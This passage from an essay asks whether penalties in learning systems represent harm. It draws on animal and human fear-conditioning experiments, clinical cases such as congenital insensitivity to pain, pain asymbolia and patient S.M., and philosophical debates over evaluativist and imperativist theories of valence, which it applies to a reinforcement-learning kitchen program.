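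The salt result therefore rules out a single score but does not establish that the rats expected a particular taste. Their movements make that expectation more likely. Towards the end of the lever's appearance, more than 80% of the salt-depleted rats made the tongue and paw movements that rats make when something tastes good, although their mouths were empty. But a lever with a high enough value might trigger those movements without any memory of salt.

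Salt may also be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that a salty taste lowered the activity of dopamine neurons in rats with enough salt and raised it in rats short of salt. Its authors know of no other food that can either punish or reward an animal depending on the state of its body. Rats may have evolved a mechanism specific to salt, so their flexibility about salt is weak evidence that they could revise what they had learned about a burn.

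### Telling people that the shock has changed

An experimenter can change what human volunteers expect by telling them what will happen. Stemerding, Gerlicher and colleagues (2026) did this in three experiments with 131 people, reported in *Model‐Free and Model‐Based Learning in Human Fear Conditioning*. Volunteers saw a triangle and a square, one of which preceded an uncomfortable shock to the wrist. The researchers measured how much the volunteers sweated and how hard they blinked at sudden loud noises, since people startle more when they are afraid.

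After this training, the researchers made the shock weaker or impossible. They measured how people reacted the first time each shape appeared, before anyone could learn from a new outcome. If people had revised what they expected, they should no longer have reacted more to the shape that had signalled the shock.

| Change after training | Extra sweating at the shock shape | Extra startle at the shock shape |
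|---|---|---|
| Told that the shock would now be weak (40 people) | Disappeared | Remained |
| Shock electrodes removed without explanation (39 people) | No longer detectable, but the drop was not statistically significant | Remained |
| Shock electrodes removed, and told that no shock could come (52 people) | Disappeared | No longer detectable, but the drop was not statistically significant |

The first experiment gives the clearest contrast. After reading that the shock would be weak, the volunteers no longer sweated more at one shape than at the other, but they still startled more at the shape that had signalled the strong shock. A mixture of two kinds of learning would produce this pattern, with sweating following what people now expected and startle following a value they had stored during training.

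Other results do not fit such a neat division. When the volunteers in the first experiment read that the strong shock would return, both reactions increased immediately, which a stored value alone would not produce. In the second experiment, many volunteers still half expected a shock after the shock electrodes were removed, for instance through the electrodes that recorded their sweating, so their startle may have reflected this remaining doubt. Stemerding and colleagues also fitted a model that estimated how much each reaction depended on each kind of learning, and found no significant difference between sweating and startle. A simpler model without learning described the data more economically.

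An earlier study they discuss supports the idea that the startle response itself depends on both earlier learning and what people currently expect. People told to expect no more shocks still startled at first, but their startle faded faster than that of people who had not been told this.

The three experiments also changed different things. Weakening a shock makes it less bad, while removing an electrode makes it less likely. A person who represents the danger should be able to distinguish the two. In *Unconditioned Stimulus Revaluation to Promote Conditioned Fear Extinction*, Zeng, Du and colleagues (2014) weakened the shock after training for one group but not for another. Both groups then expected shocks to a similar degree, as we would expect if the first group had learned that the shock was milder rather than less likely.

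### Learning about a threat without being hurt

Language can also create a fear that no shock has reinforced. In 2001 the neuroscientist Elizabeth Phelps and her colleagues told volunteers that they might receive a shock when they saw a square of one colour, and that another colour meant they were safe. No shock ever came, but the volunteers still sweated more when they saw the threatening colour, and brain scans showed more activity in the left amygdala.

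The Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot explain how the volunteers learned this. Under the rule, if the square's value started at 0 and no shock followed, the value would have stayed at 0. The volunteers had to combine a new fact about the square with what they already knew about shocks. The second animal in a revaluation test does the same, except that the volunteers learned the link between cue and shock from a sentence.

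People can also learn from what happens to someone else. In 2004 Olsson and Phelps compared people who received shocks while seeing a particular face, people who watched someone else receive the shocks, and people who were only told about them. When the faces were clearly visible, all three groups sweated more at the face linked to the shocks. The researchers then showed the faces very briefly, each followed immediately by another image, so that people could not consciously recognise them. Only those who had received or watched the shocks still reacted more to the face linked to them.

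People who were told about a danger thus seemed to react only if they could recognise the face and recall what it meant. Those who had experienced the danger, or had watched someone else experience it, reacted without needing to do so, which means that an automatic reaction to a threat does not require a penalty of one's own.

Instructed fear may also be less durable. In *Clarifying the Role of the Rostral dmPFC/dACC in Fear/Anxiety*, people who had been told of a threat seemed to expect the shock less by the end of the experiment. In another study, of 17 people who had learned through actual shocks, the difference in sweating between the two cues did not detectably shrink once the shocks stopped. The studies used different procedures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

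Monkeys can also learn to fear something by watching another monkey, but this doesn't work for every object. Around 1990, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed videos to laboratory-reared rhesus monkeys that had no fear of snakes. They edited the videos so that another monkey appeared to react with terror either to a toy snake or to artificial flowers. The monkeys that saw the snake version became afraid of snakes, but those that saw the flower version did not become afraid of flowers. The monkeys had no special difficulty noticing the flowers, since they learned to use pictures of flowers and snakes equally well when the reward was food.

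A monkey that learns this way does not have to be bitten first, but it need not represent what a snake can do. If seeing a terrified companion is itself unpleasant, the sight can act as a penalty and lower the value of whatever the companion is looking at. The observers' failure to learn a fear of flowers suggests that they had not concluded that whatever frightens another monkey could hurt them too. That failure fits better with the "prepared" learning that Seligman proposed.

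### Reactions and habits that outlast the danger

Fear can continue after people are told that a danger has passed, which suggests that it doesn't depend only on what they currently believe. In a 1977 experiment by Kenneth Hugdahl and Arne Öhman, some volunteers learned to associate a shock with pictures of snakes or spiders, and others with circles or triangles. The experimenters then told them that there would be no more shocks. The extra sweating that the pictures had caused stopped almost immediately for circles and triangles but continued for snakes and spiders.

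This shows that a reaction can persist despite information that should have ended it, at least for some cues. The finding comes from the same line of research on snakes and spiders that others have not consistently replicated, so the size of the difference between cues is uncertain. The persistence itself is less surprising, since *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy*, a 2025 review, describes conditioned reactions such as sweating and a faster heartbeat as automatic and very hard to override.

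Actions that look deliberate can also become insensitive to their outcomes. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* describes a habit as a learned link between a situation and a response, rather than an action chosen for its outcome, and connects habits with model-free learning. An experimenter can test whether avoidance has become a habit by removing the threat and seeing whether people still make the avoidance response.

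In 2014, Claire Gillan, Trevor Robbins and colleagues trained people with obsessive-compulsive disorder and a comparison group to press pedals to prevent shocks to their left or right wrist. After long training, the experimenters disconnected the electrode on one wrist, and the volunteers knew it could no longer deliver a shock. The people with the disorder were more likely than the comparison group to keep pressing the pedal that had protected that wrist. The groups did not differ in this after short training, which suggests that repetition had turned the action into a habit.

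Such habits can still come with defensive reactions. *Persistent defensive reactivity during extensive avoidance training* reports that these reactions can persist in people through a great deal of practice at avoiding a shock, whereas on the actor-critic account, fear of a signal fades as successful avoidance continues. Some of these people may have continued to expect the shock, or their bodies may have continued to react without any such expectation. We cannot tell which from the fact that someone has practiced avoiding a hazard.

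### How animals and people fare on three tests

There is strong evidence that people can revise what they have learned about a hazard without experiencing it again. They change some of their reactions when told that a shock is weaker, stronger or impossible. Rats revise their response to a cue for salt, and Rescorla's experiments suggest that they can also revise their responses to cues for shocks and noises. The results with weak shocks show that this ability is limited in rats, or at least that experimenters have not found every way to trigger it.

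Specificity is harder to assess. The salt-depleted rats distinguished salt from sugar and from nothing, so they had stored more than how bad an outcome was. But an unpleasant taste is not an injury, and separate running totals for salt and sugar could explain the result. People can name the difference between a shock and a burn, but the experiments with volunteers did not measure this because most used only one kind of aversive outcome.

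People can learn about danger through language more than any other animal can. Telling volunteers that a harmless square is dangerous can make them fear it, even if they have never received a shock from it. But the experimenter has then identified the danger for them. A stricter test of transfer would present a new hazard and leave people to recognise it, as they do when they avoid spikes in a video game they have never played. Cook and Mineka's monkeys acquired a fear without being hurt, but only of certain kinds of object.

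A single person both expects harm and stores penalties, so these experiments do not divide learners neatly into two groups. The two kinds of learning also affect each other. Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar (2022), in *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, found that people's reasoning about which action they should have taken changed the stored values of things they had merely seen at the time. Planning can therefore change a stored value before a revaluation test, so even an immediate change in behaviour during the test may not come from planning at that moment. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* also treats it as a traditional assumption that such tests reveal model-based learning.

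A person who knows that a stove is off may still pull her hand away from it because her stored penalty for touching it has not been updated. Stored penalties are therefore an ordinary part of how people learn about hazards, and finding one in a machine does not show that the machine has only stored penalties.

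## Clinical cases in which pain or fear is missing

Pain acts as a penalty that teaches most people not to touch hot stoves. A few people are born unable to feel pain, but others can still tell them what will injure them. Some patients with brain damage report pain but do not pull away from it, and one woman knows that snakes can be dangerous but wants to touch them anyway. Most people who know that something is dangerous also fear it and want to avoid it, so it is hard to tell whether these are separate abilities. Patients who lack one can help show whether the others survive without it.

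### People born without pain

The surgeon Paul Brand met several people with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare inherited condition, while he was treating leprosy, which can also destroy the sense of pain. *The Gift Nobody Wants* (Brand and Yancey, 1993) describes a girl named Tanya who bit off the tip of a finger when she was about 18 months old. Burning or biting herself gave her a tingling feeling she rather enjoyed. Her parents tried to stop her biting her fingers, but she laughed when they spanked her, and she learned to get her way by pretending to bite. By age 11 she had lost both legs and most of her fingers.

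Difficulty understanding warnings cannot explain every injury in people with congenital insensitivity to pain. *Neglected painless wounds in a child with congenital insensitivity to pain* (Akhaddar and Malih, 2014) describes a 13-year-old boy with normal mental development who had mutilated a finger and lost a toe. Understanding can still be a problem for some patients. A toddler may not understand a warning, and older patients can also have difficulty, since *Case Study of a Rare Genetic Disorder* (Mughal and Farhat, 2021) lists reduced mental ability among the symptoms of one form of the condition.

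Brand also describes Jane, a 20-year-old student in Canada whose neurologist thought she was usually very careful. When her car slid off an icy road, she tried to lift one of its wheels and heard a crack. She freed the car and drove to the hospital, where an X-ray showed that she had broken her back. Some weeks later she felt hot in her plaster cast and tore it off, injuring her fingers. The bone healed badly and later severed her spinal cord, and she died of a urinary infection whose warning signs she could not feel. Soon after Brand told this story to his own patients as a warning, he found one of them, James, sitting astride a hot car engine on the stumps of his legs and leaning his full weight on a sharp-edged wrench.

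Pain provides information as well as a motive to avoid danger. James may have known about the danger and lacked only the motive, but Jane could not feel that her back was about to give way, however careful she was. Brand had people walk and run in socks that turned blue under pressure. A healthy colleague who ran eight miles kept shifting his weight to different parts of his feet without thinking about it, while patients with leprosy put pressure on the same spots throughout much shorter runs. A patient could know that running is hard on the feet without knowing which part of the foot needed a rest.

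Some of Brand's patients did much better when they had other ways to detect danger or injury. At his hospital in Carville, Louisiana, staff taught people with leprosy to test bathwater with a thermometer and check tools for sharp edges, and used heat images to find inflammation under the skin. Surgeons there had performed 27 amputations in the six years before this campaign and performed none in the next few years. One man still had feeling in a coin-sized patch of his palm, which he used to test hot cups. He had kept that hand free of damage for 15 years.

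Brand did not have the same success with patients who had never felt pain. People with leprosy usually lose sensation only after some years, so most of the leprosy patients would have remembered what a burn feels like. That memory might explain the difference, but only three patients at Carville had the congenital condition when Brand arrived.

### A warning device without pain

Brand and engineers at Louisiana State University then tried to build a substitute for pain. They fitted gloves and socks with pressure and temperature sensors. In the first version, a device like a hearing aid hummed under normal pressure, buzzed for slight danger and gave a piercing sound for serious danger. Patients who heard the alarm while turning a screwdriver too hard kept turning, and flashing lights worked no better.

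The team decided the signal had to hurt. They taped a small electric coil under the patient's arm, where people with leprosy can usually still feel pain, and set it to deliver a harmless but painful shock when the sensors detected danger. Some volunteers dropped out. Those who stayed tended to treat the shocks as punishment for breaking rules rather than as a sign that part of their body was in danger.

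One of the most conscientious volunteers, Charles, was trying to loosen a rusted bolt on a motorcycle when the coil shocked him. He stopped, disconnected a wire under his arm, forced the bolt loose, and reconnected the wire. The team gave up after spending five years and more than a million dollars. Brand concluded that a warning has to be unpleasant and that the person must not be able to turn it off.

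His evidence for this is weaker than it seems from the story. The sensors wore out after a few hundred uses and set off false alarms, so patients had some reason to ignore the alarms. The account is also a memoir, with no comparison group and no count of the volunteers.

The shocks still show how a penalty can fail to teach someone about harm. Charles knew what the shock was supposed to mean, but he treated it as a problem in itself. When he disconnected the wire, he removed the penalty but left his hand in as much danger as before. The engineer who deletes the −10 from the kitchen program and leaves the hotplate on does the same. A stronger shock might have made Charles more careful with the wrench, but might also have made him quicker to disconnect the wire.

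### Pain that patients do not seem to mind

In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman with brain damage who hardly reacted when they pricked or pinched her or struck her with hard objects. *Pain suffering and the self* quotes their observation that she never pulled her arm back forcefully and never tried to avoid the investigator. She could still tell sharp objects from dull ones. After a prick on the hand she said that it did hurt, but she did not know what it was. She wondered whether the pain was in her heart, and clutched her chest.

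Schilder and Stengel called the condition pain asymbolia. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts only about 30 reported cases. The neurologist Marcelo Berthier and his colleagues described the best-known group, six stroke patients, in 1988. All six could recognise a stimulus as painful, but they did not withdraw from it, and their emotional reactions were absent or inappropriate. They did not react to threatening gestures either, and five did not react to spoken threats. The patients seemed unconcerned about their condition and unable to learn to protect themselves.

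Philosophers disagree about what patients with asymbolia have lost. Nikola Grahek, whose 2007 book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* drew philosophers' attention to the condition, argued that pain normally has a sensory part and a part that makes it unpleasant and moves people to act. He thought these patients have only the sensory part.

In *What pain asymbolia really shows*, Klein argues that patients with pain asymbolia have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity. Their pain may be normal, but it no longer matters to them. This would explain why they also ignore threats, which cause no pain until someone carries them out. Grahek's account needs a further explanation for that.

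David Bain combines the two views. He agrees with Klein that the patients cannot care about their bodies, but thinks this changes the pain itself. He thinks their pain lacks an evaluation of what is happening to the body as bad. This fits evaluativism, the theory that unpleasant pain includes such an evaluation.

The disagreement affects what asymbolia can show about danger. If Klein is right, a patient could recognise that a raised fist might injure her and not care. But a review of Grahek's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that damage to the relevant brain areas often leaves patients unable to appreciate a physical threat at all. If so, these patients would not be representing the danger, and their indifference would not show that someone can represent danger without being moved by it. One could ask a patient whether the fist would injure her, and whether it would injure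 somebody else, but many patients also have aphasia, a language disorder that can make such questions hard to understand.

It is not certain that patients with pain asymbolia feel pain. *Pain asymbolia is not pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2024) argues that the case reports are too few and too ambiguous to establish that they do. For example, two patients in a 1948 report repeatedly said that a pinprick did not hurt, even when it drew blood. *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain* (Duval and Klein, 2025) replies that nearly every patient in the main reports acknowledged pain at some point, and that doctors may have misdiagnosed the few who never did. It adds that a single well-documented patient can be enough to show that two abilities are separable. That principle is reasonable, but few of these patients are well documented.

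The evidence from brain damage is also uncertain. Berthier's patients had damage to the insula, a region folded deep inside the brain, but the damage often extended into neighbouring areas. Berthier also tested them soon after their strokes, when symptoms can still change. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* notes that nobody has replicated the finding. It describes a patient with extensive damage to the insula on both sides who was still emotionally aware of pain.

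### A woman who does not fear snakes

The patient known as S.M. has a rare genetic disease that destroyed both her amygdalae, brain structures central to fear conditioning. Her intelligence, memory and language are normal. *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, 2011) describes several tests of her fear, conducted when she was 44.

S.M. had told the researchers for years that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them. When they took her to an exotic pet shop, she went straight to the snakes and held one for more than three minutes. She never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. Staff told her repeatedly that the larger snakes could bite, but she asked 15 times to touch one. The researchers had to stop her from touching a tarantula. When they asked why she wanted to touch something she knew was dangerous, she said she was curious.

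She led a group of strangers through a haunted house and rated her fear at 0 throughout. She also watched ten frightening film clips and reported little or no fear, though she said most people would probably find them scary. For three months, an electronic diary prompted her at random times to record how she felt. In 156 entries, she reported anger, sadness and other emotions, but never fear.

She also remembered being upset and angry, but not afraid, when people held her up at knifepoint and at gunpoint and when she nearly died in an episode of domestic violence. Feinstein and colleagues checked some of these events against police reports. They also observed that she had great difficulty detecting approaching threats and learning to avoid dangerous situations.

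S.M. could say that a large snake was dangerous, so she seems to have represented the danger without being moved by it. But she might also fail to notice a threat on the street until someone pointed it out, and in the pet shop a member of staff had already told her about the danger. She could also have learned some of what she knows over decades of living with her condition, by listening to what frightens people and what they say about snakes.

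Damage to the amygdala does not always have this effect. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* cites another patient who expresses a normal range of emotion, and reports that about half of patients with amygdala damage recognise fear in other people normally. Age at the time of damage may matter. According to *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice*, people whose amygdalae are damaged later in life can still recognise frightened faces, which S.M. cannot always do. People may therefore need the amygdala to learn about fear but not to use what they have learned.

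### Panic without an amygdala

S.M. can feel fear under some conditions. *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* (Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues, 2013) reports that she and two other women with damage to both amygdalae panicked after one deep breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide. They gasped, their hearts raced and they tried to tear off their masks. They described the feeling as completely new.

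All three patients with amygdala damage panicked, compared with three of 12 healthy volunteers, according to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013). If the damage had made no difference, all three patients would have been among the six people who panicked only about 4% of the time. The researchers suggest that a healthy amygdala may normally restrain panic, though three patients are too few to settle the matter.

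John Wemmie, the senior author, had expected the patients to stay calm, because he had found that the mouse amygdala detects carbon dioxide. The 2011 paper had predicted fear, on the grounds that threats from inside the body probably trigger it through the brainstem.

In the minutes before they inhaled the gas, many of the healthy volunteers began to sweat and their hearts sped up. The patients showed no such signs of fear beforehand, but they panicked within seconds of inhaling it. Their panic was also out of proportion to the danger. They felt as if they were in danger of dying, although researchers routinely use a single breath of this gas to cause panic that lasts a minute or less.

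### Knowing without reacting, and reacting without knowing

The clearest evidence that knowledge and reaction can occur separately is from an earlier experiment with S.M. In 1995 Antoine Bechara and colleagues repeatedly showed coloured slides to S.M. and two other patients, and sounded a startlingly loud horn after one colour. They measured whether the patients began to sweat when they saw that colour, and later asked them which colour had come before the horn. One of the other patients had damage to the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of facts and events. The third had damage to both the hippocampus and the amygdala.

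| Damaged area | Sweated at the warning colour | Could say which colour it was |
|---|---|---|
| Amygdala (S.M.) | No | Yes |
| Hippocampus | Yes | No |
| Both | No | No |

The patient with hippocampal damage sweated at the colour, which shows that a person can react to a warning without being able to say what it warns of. It also means that a weak horn can't explain why S.M. did not sweat. A stored value for the colour, like the kitchen program's Q, would be enough to produce the sweating. The experiment shows that the brain can learn a warning in two separable ways, but it involved only one patient of each kind and a noise that hurt nobody, and it doesn't show that either patient represented harm.

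These cases show why a machine's behaviour can be misleading, although they are not evidence of how it is built. Someone who saw only S.M.'s behaviour in the pet shop would have concluded that she did not know snakes could bite. A machine could likewise represent a danger without avoiding it, and the reverse is also possible, so experimenters have to test for representation and avoidance separately, as researchers have done with harmfulness and refusal in language models.

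## Philosophical theories of what fear and pain represent

S.M. could say that a large snake was dangerous without being afraid of it. In most people the judgment and the fear go together, and many philosophers think that fear is a way of representing danger. Others deny this, and the dispute affects what we can fairly expect of a machine. If human fear and pain do not represent harm, people must represent it in some other way, perhaps through perception or belief. A machine whose penalties do not represent harm might also represent it in some other way.

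### Fear of a growling dog

Suppose a woman is afraid of a growling dog. According to the content view, her fear represents the dog as dangerous, much as seeing a tomato represents it as red. Jesse Prinz and Christine Tappolet defend versions of this view that liken emotions to perceptions. Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni defend the rival attitude view, on which her fear represents the dog but not its danger. They hold that fear is an attitude toward the dog, and that this attitude is correct if the dog is dangerous.

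Grzankowski, in *Do emotions represent values and how can we tell?*, explains the attitude view by comparing fear to a kick. If someone kicks a ball softly, the softness belongs to the kick and not to the ball. Danger would similarly belong to the way the person represents the dog. In a slightly simplified version of his notation, the two views are:

Content view: R(person, ⟨dog, dangerousness⟩)

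Attitude view: Represents-as-dangerous(person, dog)

R stands for a relation such as perceiving or judging, and the angle brackets enclose what the person represents. In the second line she represents only the dog, and danger helps define the relation. The two lines could easily be two ways of writing the same thing. Grzankowski argues that for the difference to be real, attitude theorists must hold that nothing in her fear represents danger.

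Deonna and Teroni support their view by comparing emotion with belief. A child can believe that grass is green without having any concept of truth. The belief is correct only if it is true, but truth is not part of what the child believes. Danger might likewise make fear correct without being part of what fear represents. Grzankowski objects that this argument shows only that fearing a dog differs from fearing *that* the dog is dangerous, which content theorists can accept. They claim that fearing a dog consists in something like perceiving or judging it to be dangerous.

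He is also unconvinced by the main argument for the content view, which is that someone who fears a harmless spider has got something wrong, so her fear must have represented the spider as dangerous. Things can be appropriate or inappropriate without representing anything. Taking an umbrella when it rains is appropriate, but it does not represent anything as prudent. Schroeter, Schroeter and Jones make the same point in *Do Emotions Represent Values?* about salivation, which is appropriate when there is food to digest. Salivating at a wax apple is inappropriate, but it does not misrepresent the apple. An error is evidence of representation only if it is an inaccuracy, and a needless fear might instead be inappropriate in the way that salivating at a wax apple is.

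Grzankowski thinks experiments could help decide between the two views. The gear that drives a watch's minute hand moves with the hand, and a watchmaker designed it to do so, but it does not seem to represent where the hand is. A foraging desert ant, by contrast, keeps track of its distance and direction from the nest and uses this information to head straight home. If an experimenter moves the ant, it runs to where the nest would have been if the ant had not been moved, finds nothing there, and searches in widening loops until it reaches the nest. The absent nest cannot be guiding this search, so the ant seems to have an internal stand-in for home.

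The content view predicts that fear involves a similar stand-in for danger, which several mental processes can use even when nothing dangerous is there. On the attitude view, fear is an operation on other representations and provides no such stand-in. People evidently have some stand-in for danger, since they can plan a walk that avoids a dog they cannot see. Showing that it belongs to fear rather than to a separate belief about the dog would be harder. Grzankowski proposes this method without specifying an experiment, and leaves open which view is right.

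### Sceptics about emotional representation

Schroeter and colleagues doubt that an explanation of fear needs to mention representations of danger. They compare fear with a mechanism in certain bacteria. Tiny magnetic structures inside the bacteria line up with the earth's magnetic field, which steers the bacteria down towards the oxygen-poor water they need. A mechanical account explains everything the bacteria do, so it makes no difference whether an observer describes the structures as representing north, oxygen-poor water or safety.

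To show that fear is not like this, content theorists would have to establish three things. Fear must contain an internal structure that can combine with representations of different objects, such as a dog or a cliff. That structure must be accurate or inaccurate in its own right, not only because an observer interprets it that way. And it must attribute danger, rather than some other property, to the object.

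The last requirement is hard to meet even for simple perception. A frog snaps at any small, dark, moving object within range, and will keep snapping at indigestible pellets indefinitely. Schroeter and colleagues conclude that its visual system represents a small, dark, moving object rather than food. By the same reasoning, someone who flinches at anything looming towards her may represent only that it is looming.

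Prinz tries to meet this requirement by appealing to evolution. On his account, fear represents danger because it evolved to help animals deal with danger. Schroeter and colleagues object that the reason a capacity evolved may not explain what an individual does with it now. For example, a child prefers ice cream to broccoli because ice cream is sweet. A taste for sweetness probably evolved because it led our ancestors to nutritious food, but if the child were choosing nutrients, we would expect her to reject artificial sweeteners.

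Schroeter and colleagues contrast emotion with vision, drawing on the philosopher Tyler Burge. The image that a plate casts on the eye changes as the viewer moves, but the visual system consistently estimates the plate's shape as round. This gives researchers a reason to say that vision represents shape and can get it wrong. Schroeter and colleagues see no sign that the emotional system produces a similarly stable estimate of danger, though they do not rule it out.

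These doubts are about emotions, not about whether people can think that a dog is dangerous. But the same standard can be applied to machines. Schroeter and colleagues imagine a robot that passes for a person in conversation but looks up every movement in a giant table of possible sensory inputs. On the theory they adopt, the robot would fail the standard and does not represent danger, because it has no internal structure that stands for danger. Philosophers who attribute thoughts on the basis of behaviour alone could say that it does represent danger.

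### Whether danger comes before fear

Kevin Mulligan, Jean Moritz Müller and Olivier Massin hold that a person must represent something as dangerous before she can fear it. For example, she sees a tiger leap, takes it to be dangerous, and responds to that danger with fear. If this reactive theory is right, a person with no fear could recognise danger just as well as anyone else.

Díaz and Tappolet, in *Reasons for Fear*, reply that someone can be afraid simply because a tiger is about to attack her, without first classifying it as dangerous, and that her fear may be what makes her aware of the danger. Müller had argued that we speak of emotions, unlike perceptions, as "directed towards" things. Díaz and Tappolet searched a collection of more than a billion words of American English and found no instances of "fear directed towards" or several similar phrases. This weakens Müller's argument,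 but the way people talk about fear is poor evidence of how it works.

S.M.'s case may be better evidence, though it doesn't clearly support either side. Her knowledge about snakes fits the reactive theory, but her difficulty detecting approaching threats is what we would expect if fear normally helps people notice them.

### Unpleasantness as a description

Fear and pain also have valence, which is the pleasant or unpleasant side of a mental state. Philosophers disagree about whether valence is more like a description or a command. A description, such as "The door is closed," can be true or false, while a command, such as "Close the door!", can only be obeyed or ignored. Evaluativists think an unpleasant experience describes something as bad. Imperativists think it commands the person to get less of something.

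*On Valence* (Carruthers, 2023) defends an evaluativist theory in which unpleasantness represents adaptive disvalue, meaning roughly that something lowers an animal's chances of surviving and passing on its genes. The animal can represent this without a concept of badness, just as people can sense that one pile has more in it than another without counting.

According to Carruthers, natural selection has fixed the disvalue of some things, including tissue damage, nausea and signs of immediate danger. Other things acquire disvalue through learning, such as a food that an animal ate before falling ill. Unpleasantness reliably indicates that something is bad for the animal, and Carruthers argues that this is why it came to guide decisions and learning. He favours theories of representation in which a signal represents whatever it carries information about, if that information explains the signal's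 role. Under these theories, unpleasantness would represent adaptive disvalue.

### Unpleasantness as a command

Colin Klein likens pain to hunger and thirst, which insistently command us to act but give little detail about what has gone wrong. His theory is mainly about the sensation of pain, and other philosophers disagree about whether it also covers pain's unpleasantness. Carruthers thinks it does not. Kauppinen (2020), in *Relational Imperativism About Affective Valence*, credits Klein with explaining unpleasantness by a second command, to stop having the sensation.

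Manolo Martínez thinks the command is about the body. The pain of a twisted ankle indicates damage there, and its unpleasantness is a command to make the damage go away. Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward hold instead that the command is about the experience itself, with the content "Less of me!" In *Valence*, Barlassina gives the example of someone who eats a hot pepper and rushes to drink milk, even though she knows her mouth is undamaged. He argues that if the unpleasantness only represented damage, knowing there was none should have stopped her, whereas a command to have less of the burning sensation still makes sense.

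Kauppinen objects that unpleasant feelings often do not move us to get rid of them. A grieving person wants the dead person back, and someone afraid of a bear wants to get away from the bear, not take a pill for fear. Carruthers adds that people stare at gruesome accidents, although the command "Less of me!" should make them look away.

In Kauppinen's version of imperativism, an unpleasant experience includes both a description and a command. A person's fear of a bear represents a bear that might do something she would hate, and commands her to prevent this by seeking safety. The command has authority because it serves a concern she already has, such as not getting hurt. Kauppinen uses this to explain pain asymbolia, in which the concern for one's own body may be missing. He also thinks the command makes the bear appear as something to flee from, and that this may be all evaluativists mean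 by representing it as bad.

On both sides' accounts, someone can represent damage as bad without the experience being unpleasant. In *Beyond good and bad*, Barlassina (2020) describes a patient who looks in a mirror after a botched dental operation. His mouth looks badly damaged, but he has had so much anaesthetic that the sight does not bother him. Barlassina presents this as a counterexample to evaluativism. Carruthers replies that the patient recognises the damage as bad by applying a concept, which differs from the more primitive representation that makes an experience unpleasant. If the patient can represent damage as bad without unpleasantness, a machine that has no unpleasant experiences might be able to as well.

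The equations for learning fit both theories equally well. In *The informational profile of valence*, Martínez and Barlassina describe Pablo, who expects a carambola to be delicious and is disappointed. A rule like the kitchen program's would lower the number he has stored for the fruit. An evaluativist would say that he now represents the fruit as less good, and an imperativist would say that the command to eat it has become weaker. Carruthers accepts that imperativists can explain this kind of learning, but thinks the explanation does not need commands.

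### The informational argument

Martínez and Barlassina try to settle the dispute by asking what an unpleasant experience carries information about. They propose that a mental state is a description if it carries more information about the world than about behaviour, a command if it carries more about behaviour, and both if it carries equal amounts. They consider this a useful guide to content, not a definition.

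The information that one thing carries about another is the amount by which learning the first reduces our uncertainty about the second:

information = uncertainty before − uncertainty after

Researchers often measure it in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Martínez and Barlassina apply the idea to a 1976 study by G. D. Mower, which found that how pleasant a temperature feels depends on how warm the body already is. A simplified version has four equally likely cases:

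| Body | Surroundings | Feeling | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Warm | Pleasant | Stay |
| Cold | Cold | Unpleasant | Leave |
| Hot | Warm | Unpleasant | Leave |
| Hot | Cold | Pleasant | Stay |

If we learn only that someone has a pleasant feeling, her surroundings are still equally likely to be warm or cold, so the feeling carries 0 bits of information about them. It also carries 0 bits about her body temperature, but 1 bit about her behaviour, because she is certain to stay. Martínez and Barlassina conclude that the feeling is a command.

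They make a similar point about choosing between an apple and a glass of water. In their example, imagining the apple has a pleasantness of +5 for a hungry person and −1 for a thirsty person, although the apple is the same. The numbers predict the person's choice but contain little information about the apple. They also argue that valence arises late in the process that leads from the senses to action, after the brain has combined information about the world and the body. They take this as further evidence that valence is a command.

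Martínez and Barlassina expect evaluativists to object that they measured information about the wrong thing. Unpleasantness might represent whether the surroundings are good or bad for the body, rather than the temperature of either. In the table, the feeling also carries 1 bit about this, so the amounts are equal, and by Martínez and Barlassina's own principle the feeling is both a description and a command. They answer that "cold body and warm surroundings, or hot body and cold surroundings" is a list of unrelated conditions, and that minds tend to represent unified properties instead.

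That answer is not convincing, because the two pleasant cases share a feature that matters for survival. In both, the surroundings bring the body back towards its normal temperature. Danger also depends on both the world and the body, as with the plate that would burn a child's hand but not a rubber fingertip. A state that represents danger *to someone* therefore has to combine information about both. It might do this while carrying little information about the plate's temperature or the skin's toughness taken separately.

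The argument does not rule out a command either. Carruthers had already conceded that unpleasantness might be both an evaluation and a command, but thought that evaluativism should be accepted unless imperativists could show that a description was not enough. He also argued that a command to act should involve brain areas that plan actions or maintain goals, whereas valence mostly involves others, including the orbitofrontal cortex, which neuroscientists associate with the value of outcomes. Martínez and Barlassina reply that the command "less of this" does not specify how to get less, and that a person can ignore it, as a marathon runner in pain may fully intend to keep going. They also think that neuroscientists usually use "value" to mean something that guides choice, so it is unclear how much the location of valence in the brain can show.

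### Applying the theories to a penalty

These philosophers write about people and animals, so applying their theories to a program's penalty goes beyond their claims. If burns and lost tokens are equally common in the kitchen program and each brings a reward of −10, the penalty carries 0 bits of information about which one happened. But the stored values determine whether a program that always takes the highest-valued action will touch the hotplate. By Martínez and Barlassina's principle, a stored value therefore looks like a command rather than a description.

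If imperativism is right, the unpleasantness of a burn, like the program's penalty, is closer to a command than to a description. The contrast between people and machines then narrows, because human unpleasantness would not provide a description of harm either. A designer could give −10 only for burns and −5 for lost tokens, so that the penalty carried 1 bit of information about which had happened. But a gear in a watch also carries information without seeming to represent anything.

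Some differences between pain and the penalty would remain. A person in pain usually feels where the damage is, and the kitchen program's penalty includes nothing like this. Pain can also make her pull her hand away at once, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the program usually does not receive the penalty as an input it can react to. The training rule uses the penalty to change how the program will act later, so if the penalty is a command, the training rule carries it out. On Kauppinen's theory, the penalty would be even less like pain, because an unpleasant experience also requires a description of the situation and a concern that gives the command its authority.

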